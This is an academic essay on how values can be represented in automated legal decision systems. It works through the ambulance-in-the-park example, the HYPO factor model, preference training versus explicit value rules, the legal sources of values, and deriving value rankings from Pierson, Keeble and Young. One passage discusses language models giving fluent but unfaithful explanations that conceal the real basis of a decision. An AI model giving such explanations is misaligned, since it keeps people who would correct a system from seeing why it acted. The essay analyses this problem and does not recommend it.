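# Encoding Values in Automated Legal Reasoning: Representation, Explanation and Legal Justification

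## Where values can enter an automated legal decision

Automated legal reasoning is the use of computer programs to reach or support legal conclusions, such as whether a person qualifies for citizenship, a company stole a trade secret, or a driver owes a fine. Researchers have worked on it since the 1970s, in a field called AI and law. Much of what such a program does is match facts to rules. This becomes difficult when two rules conflict, or two earlier decisions support opposite outcomes, and the program has to prefer one. That preference usually rests on a value, meaning a general good, such as safety or legal certainty, that a rule or decision can promote or demote. A designer can put the value in the premises the program reasons from, in a check on the finished answer, or in the trained parameters of a language model. This choice largely determines what explanation anyone can later give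 the losing party.

### Rules, and where deduction stops

The simplest design treats law as logic. Legal rules are written as conditionals, and the program applies them to the facts to deduce the result. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as such a program. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a history of the field by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, describes how a user could ask such a program "how?" and get back the sequence of inferences that led from the entered facts to the conclusion. That sequence is an early example of a trace, the recorded chain from facts, rules and (in later systems) values to the conclusion.

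A famous invented rule in legal theory bans vehicles from a public park. It can be written as a conditional: if something is a vehicle and it enters the park, its driver owes a fine. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced the example in a 1957 lecture. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, which here includes ordinary cars, and a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. The car seems easy only because it would have to stay out whether the rule aims at quiet or at pedestrian safety. He asked whether the ban would also cover a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

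Later writers added more vehicles to the example, and in *No Vehicles in the Park*, Schlag (1999) lists an ambulance right after Fuller's truck. A program cannot tell whether a bicycle meets the rule's condition, but an ambulance is plainly a vehicle, so the program would fine a driver on her way to someone having a heart attack. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes cases where the language is unclear from cases where it is clear but the result is bad. He takes an older example of the second kind from the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in which a surgeon breaks a law against drawing blood in the streets by performing an emergency operation.

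A drafter can write in an exception for ambulances, and some park ordinances have one. But Hart thought nobody could list every exception in advance. Programs in AI and law therefore tend to use defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger reason or an exception overrides them. To find the exception, a court or a program may use teleological reasoning, which determines what a rule requires from the purpose it serves.

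Schauer does not think a rule's purpose should always override its words. A legal system may sensibly tell its officials to apply the words and accept an occasional bad result, because the alternative lets every judge or police officer rewrite rules to fit what they think best, and they may be mistaken. This objection is serious, and probably more so for software, which would repeat one mistaken idea of a rule's purpose in every case it handled. But anyone who sticks to the text for the sake of predictability is still making a value judgment, because they are ranking legal certainty above whatever good an exception would have done.

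### Precedents and factors

Much law comes from precedents, earlier decisions that later courts have to follow or distinguish. Programs compare cases by their factors, which are legally relevant patterns of fact that favour one party. In American trade-secrets law, it favours the plaintiff that they took measures to protect the secret, and it favours the defendant that anyone could have worked the secret out by taking the product apart. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, generated legal arguments from comparisons of this kind. One side cites a similar case that went its way, the other points to a difference that weakens the comparison or cites a case that went the opposite way, and the first side then responds.

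HYPO could generate arguments for both sides, but Bench-Capon (2001) points out in *Truth and Consequence* that it gave no insight into why a court might favour one of them. He shows where the gap lies using a representation devised by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, which turns each precedent into three rules. All the pro-plaintiff factors together are a reason to find for the plaintiff, all the pro-defendant factors together are a reason to find for the defendant, and the winning side's reason outranks the other. If past rankings settle a new case's combination of factors, the program can deduce the outcome. Otherwise, it can add a ranking in either direction without contradicting any past decision.

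That is a hard case in the sense that the logic permits both results. In the field's terms, the two sides' arguments "attack" each other because they conflict, and one "defeats" the other only if its attack succeeds. Logic identifies the attacks, but something else has to determine which of them succeed.

### Perelman, and the missing purposes

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman wrote that people who oppose each other over a decision need not have made any mistake of logic or calculation. They disagree about which rule applies, "the ends to be considered" and what their values mean. Bench-Capon borrows Perelman's example of a railway that bans dogs from its carriages. A passenger would have no real grievance if the railway also refused to carry his bear, or if it let someone else bring a chihuahua. Both decisions depart from the text of the rule but fit its purpose.

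Perelman also held that whether an argument is acceptable depends on its audience. Atkinson and Bench-Capon build this idea into their models in *Value-based Argumentation*, where an audience is a person or body identified by its value ordering, a ranking of values that settles conflicts between arguments. They observe that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018. Bad reasoning by the four dissenting justices is an unlikely explanation for these splits.

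Donald Berman and Carole Hafner brought the point into AI and law in 1993. They argued that case-based systems recorded which factors were present but left out the purposes that made those factors matter. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) quotes their remedy, which was to link each factor to the legal purposes it affects and each purpose to the party it favours. In their view, when precedents don't settle a case, the decision should go to the side whose victory better serves the social purposes that prevail at the time. They developed the idea using three old disputes over hunted animals. Recording purposes also lets a program recognise that two factors serving different purposes make two separate arguments. A program that simply pools the factors will treat them as a single stronger argument.

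### The ambulance in three designs

Suppose a city uses a program to issue park fines. A camera records an ambulance on the main path during an emergency call, the program issues a fine, and the driver asks why.

The city might have relied on an output filter, which blocks or rewrites a system's answer after the system produces it. Whatever kind of program decides to issue a fine, the filter checks its output against a list of rules: no fine above the legal maximum, no abusive wording, no fine for a registered emergency vehicle. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe hand-written guardrails of this type, which act once a system has selected its behaviour. An engineer can easily add a filter without retraining or even understanding the system, and a lawyer can read every line. If the ambulance had been on the register, the filter would have blocked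 the driver's fine.

She did receive one, though, and the operator can tell her only that it passed the checks. If her emergency was weighed against the safety of walkers, that happened earlier and somewhere else. Sileno and Zurek point out that hard limits can be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date. Anyone who wants to judge those limits in a hard case has to go back to the values.

The city might instead have used a language model and relied on preference training, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it favours outputs people rated higher. This is less fanciful than it may sound. Judges already consult such models about the meaning of words; *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions the American judge Kevin Newsom, who tried out "landscaping" on ChatGPT. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sets out the usual procedure. Developers first train a model to predict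 text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that reproduces their choices. Finally the developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. The standard preference model behind the scores takes one line:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the learned score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If "no fine, she was answering an emergency call" scores two points above "fine", the formula predicts people will choose the first answer about 88 per cent of the time.

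Nobody can identify a named value from these scores. Scores of 102 and 100 predict the same preferences as scores of 2 and 0, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Each difference is a single number, which doesn't show why a rater preferred an answer. One rater may have preferred the lenient answer because life matters more than quiet, another because it was more polite, and a third because it was shorter, but the data would be the same in all three cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, merging many people's preferences with no theory of whose preferences count.

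Some of the values may come from the pretrained language model rather than from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares ten leading reward models and finds consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of openly available language models. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

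The opacity is a matter of degree. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a method that splits a reward model's internal activity into more readable features, whose weights a developer can adjust. Finding a feature that responds to emergencies would be an informative discovery about the model, but no one with authority over the park would have put that feature there.

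Preference training, in return, can handle cases that hand-written rules do not anticipate. In Caputo's example, developers cannot formally define helpfulness but raters can recognise it, so training can approximate a goal nobody managed to write down. Legal drafting poses a similar problem. According to Hart, anyone who drafts a rule is handicapped by ignorance of future facts and uncertainty about their own aims. When a delivery robot or a mobile blood bank enters the park, a trained model will produce an answer, quite possibly a sensible one, where a set of hand-written premises may provide none. The drawback, Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, is that preferences taken out of context lose the information about why people chose as they did, and that a choice may reflect constraint or misinformation instead of a value.

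Developers can recover part of this by guiding the training with a written list of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Caputo finds it more transparent than raters' choices, since the public can read the principles and argue about them. The driver could read them too, but she would not learn which principle, if any, decided her case.

Explicit encoding writes the values into the premises, rules or priorities from which the system builds its argument. For the park, the city might write:

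- Rule 1: a vehicle in the park incurs a fine. This promotes the safety of walkers, and quiet.
- Rule 2: a vehicle answering an emergency call incurs no fine. This promotes the preservation of life.
- Ordering: life above safety, safety above quiet.

Both rules apply to the ambulance, so the argument for the fine and the argument against it attack each other. Because the ordering puts life first, the argument from Rule 2 defeats the argument from Rule 1, and the driver pays nothing. If she is fined anyway, she can find the reason in the trace. The program may never have received the emergency call as a fact, in which case she can produce the dispatch log. Or someone may have ranked the safety of walkers above life, in which case she can ask who did so and with what authority. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) analyses a dispute of the same form over a customer's shared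 credentials, attaches a value to each argument, and stresses that different courts may order the values differently.

Somebody has to write the rules and value rankings for each type of case, and they cover only the situations that person thought of. A ranking can also be too blunt. If the ambulance speeds through a crowd to reach someone with a sprained ankle, "life above safety" seems the wrong rule to apply, and the designer needs balancing, which compares how far each option promotes or harms several values. A city could combine the designs, for instance by using a language model to read the incident report and written rules to resolve the conflict of values.

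### Explaining a decision and justifying it

When the driver asks why she was fined, she may want an explanation of how the system reached its result, or a justification, meaning the legal reasons that make the result acceptable, whether or not they caused it. A judge who decides on a hunch and afterwards writes a sound opinion has justified the decision but not explained how it was reached. A technical report showing that the model fines large white vehicles would explain the fine but give no legal reason for it.

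This matters for a fair view of preference training. Asked for reasons, a language model can generate a fluent paragraph about emergencies and public safety. That paragraph may have low faithfulness, meaning that it does not report what determined the result, and experiments on language models give some reason to worry about this. An official could still check the reasons, find them legally sound and adopt them, and the city would then have a justification regardless of how the model reached its result. Human judges are open to the same suspicion, and Caputo writes of their "black box cognition" and after-the-fact rationalisation. An unfaithful paragraph is harmful because it hides the real ground of the decision from anyone who wants to correct the system, and the same ground may affect many later fines.

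Justification has two levels, which the legal theorists Jerzy Wróblewski and Robert Alexy called internal and external. Internal justification shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. The ambulance is a vehicle, it was in the park, and vehicles in the park incur a fine, so the driver owes one. External justification defends the premises. The driver accepts the inference, but she asks why the rule should cover ambulances at all and why the safety of walkers should outrank a patient's life. Perelman thought the important part of a judge's work was "the way the judge justifies his premises", since the deliberation is over by the time anyone can write out the syllogism.

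The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a similar distinction in 1958 between a warrant, the rule that connects an argument's data to its claim, and the backing that supports the warrant, which in law is usually a statute or a precedent. Explicit encoding provides internal justification with almost no extra work, since the trace is the derivation. It also makes the value ordering a visible premise, which needs backing like any other. If a programmer entered "life above safety, safety above quiet" because it seemed reasonable, the driver can see and dispute that ordering but doesn't yet have a reason to accept it.

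## Choosing the values and showing their legal authority

The fined driver can see that the city's program ranks life, safety and quiet, but she may reasonably ask how those three values were chosen. Before anyone ranks values, a designer has to decide what may count as a value, and on whose authority.

Researchers have often left the meaning of "value" open. For *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner looked for work on value-based reasoning, in which a program chooses or justifies actions by the values they serve. They searched three databases and the papers of two workshops for open-access computer science articles in English from 2000 onwards, then screened 399 candidates by title and abstract and kept 57. They answered nine questions about each article, including how it defined a value and whether it ranked values. Many articles had no explicit definition. In some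 the meaning was assumed, and in others the word was a placeholder that a later user could fill. The definitions that did appear mostly amounted to "abstract principles that guide behaviour".

The sample leans towards one research community, since 16 of the 57 articles came from a single workshop. Placeholders are also reasonable in an article about the logic of orderings, where "v1" and "v2" work as well as "life" and "quiet", but they are inadequate in a program that fines people.

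Morgan and Wyner also found systems that are designed to promote a value but don't represent it. One model for allocating school places is meant to promote educational equality, but its rules cover only factors such as grade thresholds and disability. A parent whose child was not given a place could read every rule and find nothing that connects a threshold to equality. If the designers had the wrong idea of equality, the parent could not tell from the trace.

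### Five places to look

Many statutes state their purposes, and in some countries courts must take account of them. In Australia, section 15AA of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, in its 2024 compilation, requires courts to prefer the reading that best achieves an Act's purpose or object. A designer who encodes an Australian statute's stated purpose is therefore doing roughly what a judge there must do. But the statute's wording still comes first. An article in Hearsay, a Queensland barristers' journal, quotes the principle that the enacted language is the surest guide to legislative intent, while noting that statute now compels courts to consider purpose. Queensland's version of the rule adds that it does not create or extend criminal liability, so a program could not rely on it to treat a harmless act as an offence on the ground that punishing the act would serve the statute's aims.

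Purposes that appear only in committee reports or ministers' speeches have weaker authority. Australia's Act has a section on using such material. In the United States, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1993 that the greatest defect of legislative history was "its illegitimacy" (cited in Siegel 2007). Legislators vote on the text, and a majority may never have supported a committee's account of its purpose. Such material could therefore be a more acceptable source for a value in Australia than in the United States.

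Constitutional rights have the highest legal rank. Section 15A of the Australian Act makes other Acts subject to the Constitution, so a designer can adopt the rule that a statute's purpose cannot justify a result the Constitution forbids. Rights can also protect minorities from values that a majority would impose. But these rights are so broad that a program can do little with "equality" until courts have applied it to particular disputes, and the text may not rank two rights that conflict.

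Precedents supply that detail. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, observe that decisions often turn on which value a judge prefers, so a body of case law reveals some of a society's priorities. They advise against mining large sets of cases to find these priorities. A pattern found that way gets its authority from the number of cases that fit it, whereas in law a single decision by the right court can create an exception. Judges do not always name the value they rely on, and one outcome may be consistent with several values, so methods for extracting an ordering of values from precedents have to deal with this ambiguity.

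Some lists of values come ready-made from psychology. The most popular in Morgan and Wyner's sample is Shalom Schwartz's, which has ten values: security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. Evidence from many cultures supports the list, which also describes how the values relate to each other. For example, benevolence tends to conflict with power, while conformity and security are compatible. Many articles use only some of the ten values, which may lose those relations.

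A list like this can help a designer notice a missing value. But it describes what people care about, and no legislature has adopted it as a ground for decisions. Its ten values include hedonism, which would not justify a ruling on appeal, but not legal certainty, which courts often invoke. A list made for law, such as the one by the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld, is closer to what courts use.

The last candidate is what developers or users prefer. Preferences are easy to collect and can cover matters on which there is no law. But like the raters' comparisons in preference training, they come without reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a problem in a public dispute. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the data show a difference in taste but leave out the arguments each group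 would have made.

Asking people for principles instead of choices partly solves this. Caputo describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which gathered suggestions from about a thousand people and reduced them to 75 principles for training a model. That model performed as well as one trained on the company's own list, and showed less bias. However, only principles with majority support were included, and substantial groups disagreed on questions such as whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. The volunteers, who took part through a website, have no recognised power to impose their principles on others, such as a driver in a park. A legislature also overrules minorities, but it has that power, and courts can check it.

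### The argument from legitimacy

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue for using law to steer all kinds of AI systems, including coding agents and medical tools, rather than documents that companies write for themselves. They reason that people in a democracy may never agree on whether an action is right, but often share a procedure for settling whether it is lawful. The procedure is ideally public, citizens can take part in it, and officials have to give reasons. This gives people who would have chosen differently a reason to accept the results, which a company's list of principles does not. Law also has established methods for handling conflicts between values, such as proportionality analysis, whereas company documents have tended to list conflicting values with little guidance on how to handle the conflict.

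Kolt and colleagues want designers to borrow the law's methods of interpretation as well as its content. In one of their examples, a system has a general instruction to "respect privacy", and someone asks it to identify the people behind some anonymous social media accounts. The word "privacy" does not settle whether the system should comply, so a system using legal methods would consider how similar cases were decided and what the instruction was meant to achieve.

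A designer who takes values from law still has to choose a jurisdiction, the relevant areas of law and a method of interpretation. These choices can change the outcome of a case. A program that follows the plain words of the park rule fines the ambulance, while one that follows the rule's purpose probably doesn't. The legitimacy argument is strongest for the words a legislature enacted, and it weakens with each step the designer takes beyond them. If a council passes a by-law "for the safety and quiet enjoyment of park users", it authorises those two values, but not an engineer's view that safety outranks quiet or that a bicycle bell counts against quiet. Somebody with authority needs to approve those judgements too.

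### Broad principles or decided cases

Legal theorists disagree about how general a legal value should be. Caputo compares two of them, Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein.

Dworkin held that nobody can understand a legal text without the principles behind it. His ideal judge lists the principles that might decide a case, then discards any that past decisions contradict or that don't state a real principle of justice. Dworkin applies this method to *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a mother who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a road accident. One of his six candidate principles would compensate people for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. He rejects it because the distinction has no moral basis. If several principles survive, the judge chooses the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light. She considers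 both her own view of justice and the community's political convictions, and must choose between them when they conflict.

Sunstein thinks lawyers don't reason like this and shouldn't. They argue by analogy from decided cases and use principles no more general than the dispute requires. Two judges might agree that an ambulance driver owes no fine, one because life is sacred and the other because fines should deter only avoidable conduct. They can decide the case without settling whose reason is right. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and values it because it lets people with incompatible philosophies live under the same decisions.

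One objection to analogy is that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a judge needs a standard for deciding which respects matter. An ambulance is like a delivery van in weight and like a doctor running across the grass in urgency. Sunstein concedes that analogy can't produce that standard on its own, but he replies that broad principles are more dangerous because a judge can make them support almost anything. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appeal to the public welfare.

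Caputo concludes that the two approaches depend on each other, since principles get their content from applications and analogies need principles to guide them. A designer should therefore store each value with the cases that fix its meaning, including cases where a court refused to apply it. If there are few cases, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) suggests that a person pick a principle, have a language model generate situations in which it might apply, and mark the applications that match what they meant. Councillors could do this for "the safety of walkers", and might find that they disagree about mobility scooters. The same paper warns that a model may mostly produce typical examples, while disputes tend to arise from unusual ones.

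### Values held as plain text

A designer could also write the values in ordinary sentences and leave a language model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text" and argue that it gives no reliable basis for reasoning. They imagine a student asking a model that has been instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could be helpful in some sense by supplying the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the concepts without giving the answers. Nothing in the instruction relates helpfulness to learning or honesty, so the model falls back on patterns from its training and may respond differently next time. If the result is bad, a developer can't tell whether the model misinterpreted "helpful", misinterpreted another value such as "safe", or combined them badly. Adding another sentence to the instructions may cause problems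 elsewhere.

Edelman and colleagues exempt law from this criticism because, although laws are texts, they come with precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles, which provide the structure that a bare list of principles lacks. They propose several ways of adding structure. For instance, a designer might accept a norm only if it came from a legitimate process, or accept a new value only if it corrects a demonstrable error in an old one. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

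Plain text works better in practice than one might expect from their argument. Caputo reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model recognised harmful content better than one trained on human ratings, though more specific principles allowed finer control. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but a legal system must also show how a value led to a decision, and a sensible answer based on an uninterpreted sentence doesn't show that.

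A program can consistently apply "Life > safety" as a relation between two labels, but the notation doesn't specify what "safety" covers any more than the English word does. The meaning has to come from the rules and cases that the designer attaches to the label.

### Unjust law, missing law and divided judges

Legislatures have enacted slavery and racial discrimination, so a value can have full legal authority and still be abhorrent. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would clearly not comply with such laws. They are less sure about a valid tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. A program that applies this law will repeat the injustice in every case, but letting programs choose which laws to follow threatens the equal application of law. Kolt and colleagues suggest falling back on human rights in international law. This works for extreme cases such as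 slavery but helps less with the tax, because human rights are at least as abstract as constitutional rights, and somebody still has to decide whether the tax violates them.

Bench-Capon and Modgil answer more narrowly that a system may have good reason to break a norm when obeying it would defeat the norm's own purpose. In their hypothetical example, a park uses bollards to keep vehicles out. This looks like perfect compliance because violation is impossible, but the bollards also keep out an ambulance that a park user needs.

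They use a driving example to show that the same reasoning can determine how to break a norm. A driver in Britain, who must keep left, comes up behind a stationary obstacle. Stopping is safe but ends her progress, and driving on means a crash. She could also move into the right-hand lane or mount the pavement. If a car is coming towards her, changing lanes risks a head-on collision, and most people would stop. If the road is clear, changing lanes lets her continue and endangers nobody, so it is better than both stopping and mounting the pavement, where there may be pedestrians.

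This justifies breaking a rule only for the sake of the values the rule serves. If a statute exists to maintain racial hierarchy, reasoning from its purpose will make matters worse. An objection to such a statute has to come from a source that outranks it, such as a constitution, or from a person who refuses to apply it. A program that advises officials can at least flag the conflict instead of resolving it silently.

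Another objection is that there may be no law on the point. Kolt and colleagues accept that law captures only a small part of what a community values, and they describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" for good behaviour. This leaves a large gap for a general-purpose assistant, but a smaller one for a program that makes legal decisions, because the absence of a rule often settles the case. If no rule bans kites, for example, nobody owes a fine for flying one. The problem is harder when a rule applies but neither the statute nor the cases make clear which of its purposes should prevail. Lawyers can extend existing sources by analogy, but only to a point. Beyond that, someone with delegated discretion has to choose, and the program should label the result as a policy choice rather than as something already in the law.

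Judges also disagree, so "the law's values" may not be a single set. This is less of a problem when, as Sunstein observes, judges agree on an outcome despite their different philosophies, because a designer can encode that outcome without choosing between them. Where judges disagree about the outcome itself, the hierarchy of courts often determines whose view is binding.

Bench-Capon and Modgil add that more than one ordering of values can be acceptable. They use a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper in which the ant has promised food in return for the grasshopper's singing. If a failed harvest leaves only enough food for one, the ant can justify either keeping its promise and starving or breaking it and surviving. If there is plenty of food, no acceptable ordering permits the ant to refuse. Morality may therefore give only a partial order, which rules out some rankings and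 leaves others open. They say designers should choose an ordering that is acceptable to the society in which the system will act, and court decisions are one place to find it.

They see some benefit in letting different artificial agents hold different acceptable orderings of values, because a single ordering would impose the designer's view on all of them. The arrangement is much less attractive for a public authority. If two city offices ran programs with different orderings, two drivers could do the same thing on the same day, but only one would have to pay. A city should probably pick one acceptable ordering and say openly that it had a choice.

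### A record for each value

Nobody can check any of this later unless the designer wrote it down. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see design decisions such as the choice of jurisdiction and body of law, and whether or not a legal duty of disclosure applies, the city needs the same information to answer the driver. An invented entry for the park program might look like this:

| Field | Entry for "preservation of life" |
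|---|---|
| Source | The by-law's purpose clause, which names the safety of park users; an appeal decision that excused an ambulance crew |
| Wording | Preventing death or serious injury to any person |
| Scope | Fines for vehicles in city parks; no other by-law |
| Approver | The city council, on its legal officer's advice |
| Review | Every two years, and immediately after an amendment or a relevant ruling by a higher court |

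The wording excludes the sprained ankle, which is not a serious injury, so this value could not justify an ambulance speeding through a crowd to treat it. The scope stops an engineer from reusing the entry in a parking system for which the council never considered it. If a value has no legal source, the entry should label it a policy choice and name the power under which the approver made that choice. The driver then knows that complaining to the council may help her more than arguing about what the by-law means.

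Review dates are necessary because legal values change. Bench-Capon and Modgil quote Justice Thurgood Marshall's remark, in a 1972 death penalty case, that there are occasions when respect for precedent "would bow to changing values". A ranking such as "life above safety" needs its own entry because a by-law that names two values may not rank them, and the best evidence for the ranking may be how courts have decided earlier conflicts.

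## Deriving value priorities from decided cases

When a court decides a dispute with good reasons on both sides, its decision shows which reasons won. If each reason serves a value, the decision is also evidence of how the court ranks those values. Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003), in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, turned this idea into a formal method. They follow the AI and law researcher Thorne McCarty, who held that a lawyer arguing a hard case constructs a theory of the disputed rules, then tries to persuade the audience that it is better than the opponent's. In their model, a theory consists of the precedents, factors, rules and preferences that one side chooses to rely on.

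Their examples are the three hunting disputes that Berman and Hafner had used. In each, the plaintiff was pursuing wild animals, the defendant interfered, and the plaintiff wanted compensation.

- *Pierson v Post*: Post was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Pierson, the defendant, won because Post had never possessed the fox.
- *Keeble v Hickeringill*: Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond with decoys, shooting them and selling them. Hickeringill maliciously scared the ducks away with guns. Keeble, the plaintiff, won.
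- *Young v Hitchens*: Both men were commercial fishermen. While Young was closing his nets, Hitchens sped into the gap, spread his own net and caught the fish. Hitchens, the defendant, won.

The exercise is to pretend that nobody has decided *Young* yet, and to ask what the other two cases imply about it.

### From factors to a ranking of values

A factor in this method is a triple: a fact pattern, the party it favours, and the value that a decision for that party promotes when the pattern is present. Bench-Capon and Sartor use four such factors.

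| Fact | Party favoured | Value promoted | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff was earning his living | Plaintiff | Productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| The plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Enjoyment of property | *Keeble* |
| The plaintiff did not possess the animal | Defendant | Less litigation | All three |
| The defendant was earning his living | Defendant | Productivity | *Young* |

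The link between possession and litigation is the least obvious. If hunters could sue over animals they had only chased, anyone who failed to catch one might go to court and claim he saw it first.

Each factor gives a defeasible rule, such as "if the plaintiff was on his own land, find for the plaintiff". A party can merge rules that favour the same side, and the merged rule promotes all the values of its factors. For example, "if the plaintiff was earning his living on his own land, find for the plaintiff" promotes the set {productivity, property}. Rules with opposite outcomes attack each other, and an attack succeeds unless the attacked rule ranks above its attacker in the theory. If neither rule ranks above the other, each defeats the other and there is no result.

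Decided cases supply the rankings. Suppose two conflicting rules both apply to a precedent that the plaintiff won. Anyone who thinks the court used those rules has to suppose that it ranked the plaintiff's rule higher, since otherwise the two rules would have defeated each other. An axiom then connects rules to values. If V(r) is the set of values that rule r promotes,

r₁ is preferred to r₂ if and only if V(r₁) is preferred to V(r₂).

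A precedent ranks two rules, and so ranks the two sets of values they promote. That ranking then applies to any other pair of rules that promote the same two sets, even if no court has compared those rules. A theory "explains" a case if one of its rules gives the actual outcome and no other applicable rule defeats that rule.

### Working through the three cases

In this coding, *Pierson* has only one factor, the lack of possession. Only the defendant's rule applies, nothing attacks it, and the defendant wins. No factor favors the plaintiff, Post, so we cannot derive a preference between values from the case.

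In *Keeble* the defendant can again point to the lack of possession, but the plaintiff has his livelihood and his land. The plaintiff won, so

{productivity, property} > {less litigation}.

In *Young* the plaintiff has only his livelihood in his favor, which promotes {productivity}. The defendant, Hitchens, has the lack of possession and his own livelihood in his favor. Together these promote {productivity, less litigation}, since a decision for him would also discourage lawsuits. The ranking from *Keeble* doesn't apply, because Young was at sea and not on his own land.

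It seems obvious that Hitchens should win, but the method needs one more assumption to get there: a set of values is strictly better than any set that contains only some of its members. This gives

{productivity, less litigation} > {productivity}.

Assuming only that the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one would leave *Young* undecided, because the two sets could tie, and tied rules defeat each other.

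Bench-Capon and Sartor (2000) built the assumption into an earlier version of the method, presented in *Using values and theories to resolve disagreement in law*. By 2003 they no longer wanted it as a general rule, because values can interfere with each other, and if two are incompatible it may be better to promote one than to attempt both. They still expected the assumption to hold in most cases, and allowed a party to add it as a preference that no precedent supports. It is hard to see any interference in *Young*, since a clear rule about possession does not make fishing less productive.

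The assumption applies only when one set of values contains the other. Suppose a poacher catches a saleable animal on someone else's land, and the landowner takes it from him. A decision for the poacher promotes productivity and less litigation, while a decision against him promotes only property. Counting values would favour the poacher, which Bench-Capon and Sartor think is wrong. Henry Prakken's rule avoids this by ignoring the values both sides share and comparing the most important remaining value on each side. If property ranks highest, the landowner wins. But Bench-Capon and Sartor doubt that this rule is always right, because several lesser values might outweigh a greater one.

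### The plaintiff's rival theory

Young's lawyer does not have to accept this account of *Keeble*. A party chooses which factors to include in a theory, so the lawyer can leave out Keeble's land as irrelevant. The remaining factors in *Keeble* are livelihood and lack of possession, and because Keeble won, {productivity} > {less litigation}. If the lawyer also leaves out Hitchens's livelihood, *Young* has the same two factors as *Keeble* and should have the same result. *Pierson* is consistent with this theory because Post was not hunting for a living.

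Hitchens has two possible answers. One is to treat ownership of the land as relevant again and argue that Keeble won because he was earning his living on his own property, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent. This removes the support for Young's ranking but doesn't win the case, because Hitchens would still need {less litigation} > {productivity}, and neither precedent shows that.

Hitchens's better answer is to accept Young's ranking, leave the land out, and add his own livelihood. The court then has to compare {productivity, less litigation} with {productivity}, and Hitchens wins if the court accepts the assumption about larger sets. Berman and Hafner seem to have thought that the judges in *Young* reasoned in roughly this way, and that Keeble's land played no significant part in any of the three cases.

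### Choosing between theories

Both theories explain *Pierson* and *Keeble*, but they give opposite results in *Young*. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest several grounds for preferring one theory to another. A theory should explain as many precedents as possible, perhaps with more weight given to recent decisions and those of higher courts. Its preferences should not contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of rankings. It should use few factors and few "arbitrary" preferences, which explain no precedent and serve only to produce the result the party wants.

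They also see an argument for using more factors. A fuller theory is safer, because an opponent can upset a theory by pointing to a factor it omitted, as Hitchens did with the land. Whether to prefer simplicity or safety depends on whether past courts relied on the factor, which a lawyer can find out only by reading the decisions.

In a variation on *Keeble*, the facts are the same except that the plaintiff hunts on common land. Under a theory that omits land ownership as a factor, the plaintiff wins. A theory that includes it gives no answer until someone adds an arbitrary preference. If the court finds for the plaintiff, there was never any reason to think that land ownership mattered, but a decision for the defendant would justify including the factor.

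The 2000 paper put coverage of cases first and left conflicts between the other criteria unresolved. It counted coverage of factors as a merit, did not mention simplicity, and treated the preference for larger sets as well founded. So Hitchens had the best theory, and Bench-Capon and Sartor took this as a sign that their approach was somewhat predictive. The result is less clear under the 2003 criteria. Young's theory is simpler, and its one preference comes from a precedent, while Hitchens's theory depends on an assumption that no precedent supports. Hitchens has the advantage only if leaving out his livelihood counts as a serious fault, which it probably should. Once the court has decided for Hitchens, Young's theory fails on coverage because it gets *Young* wrong. The method is therefore more conclusive in hindsight than it would have been for lawyers at the time.

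### Tests on trade secret cases

A method illustrated with only three cases has hardly been tested. For *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) built CATE, a program in which a user assembles a theory by selecting cases, factors and preferences. CATE rejects any preference that would make the theory inconsistent. It also labels each ranking of two rules as coming from a named precedent, a value preference or an arbitrary choice by the user, so readers can see which parts of the theory have legal support.

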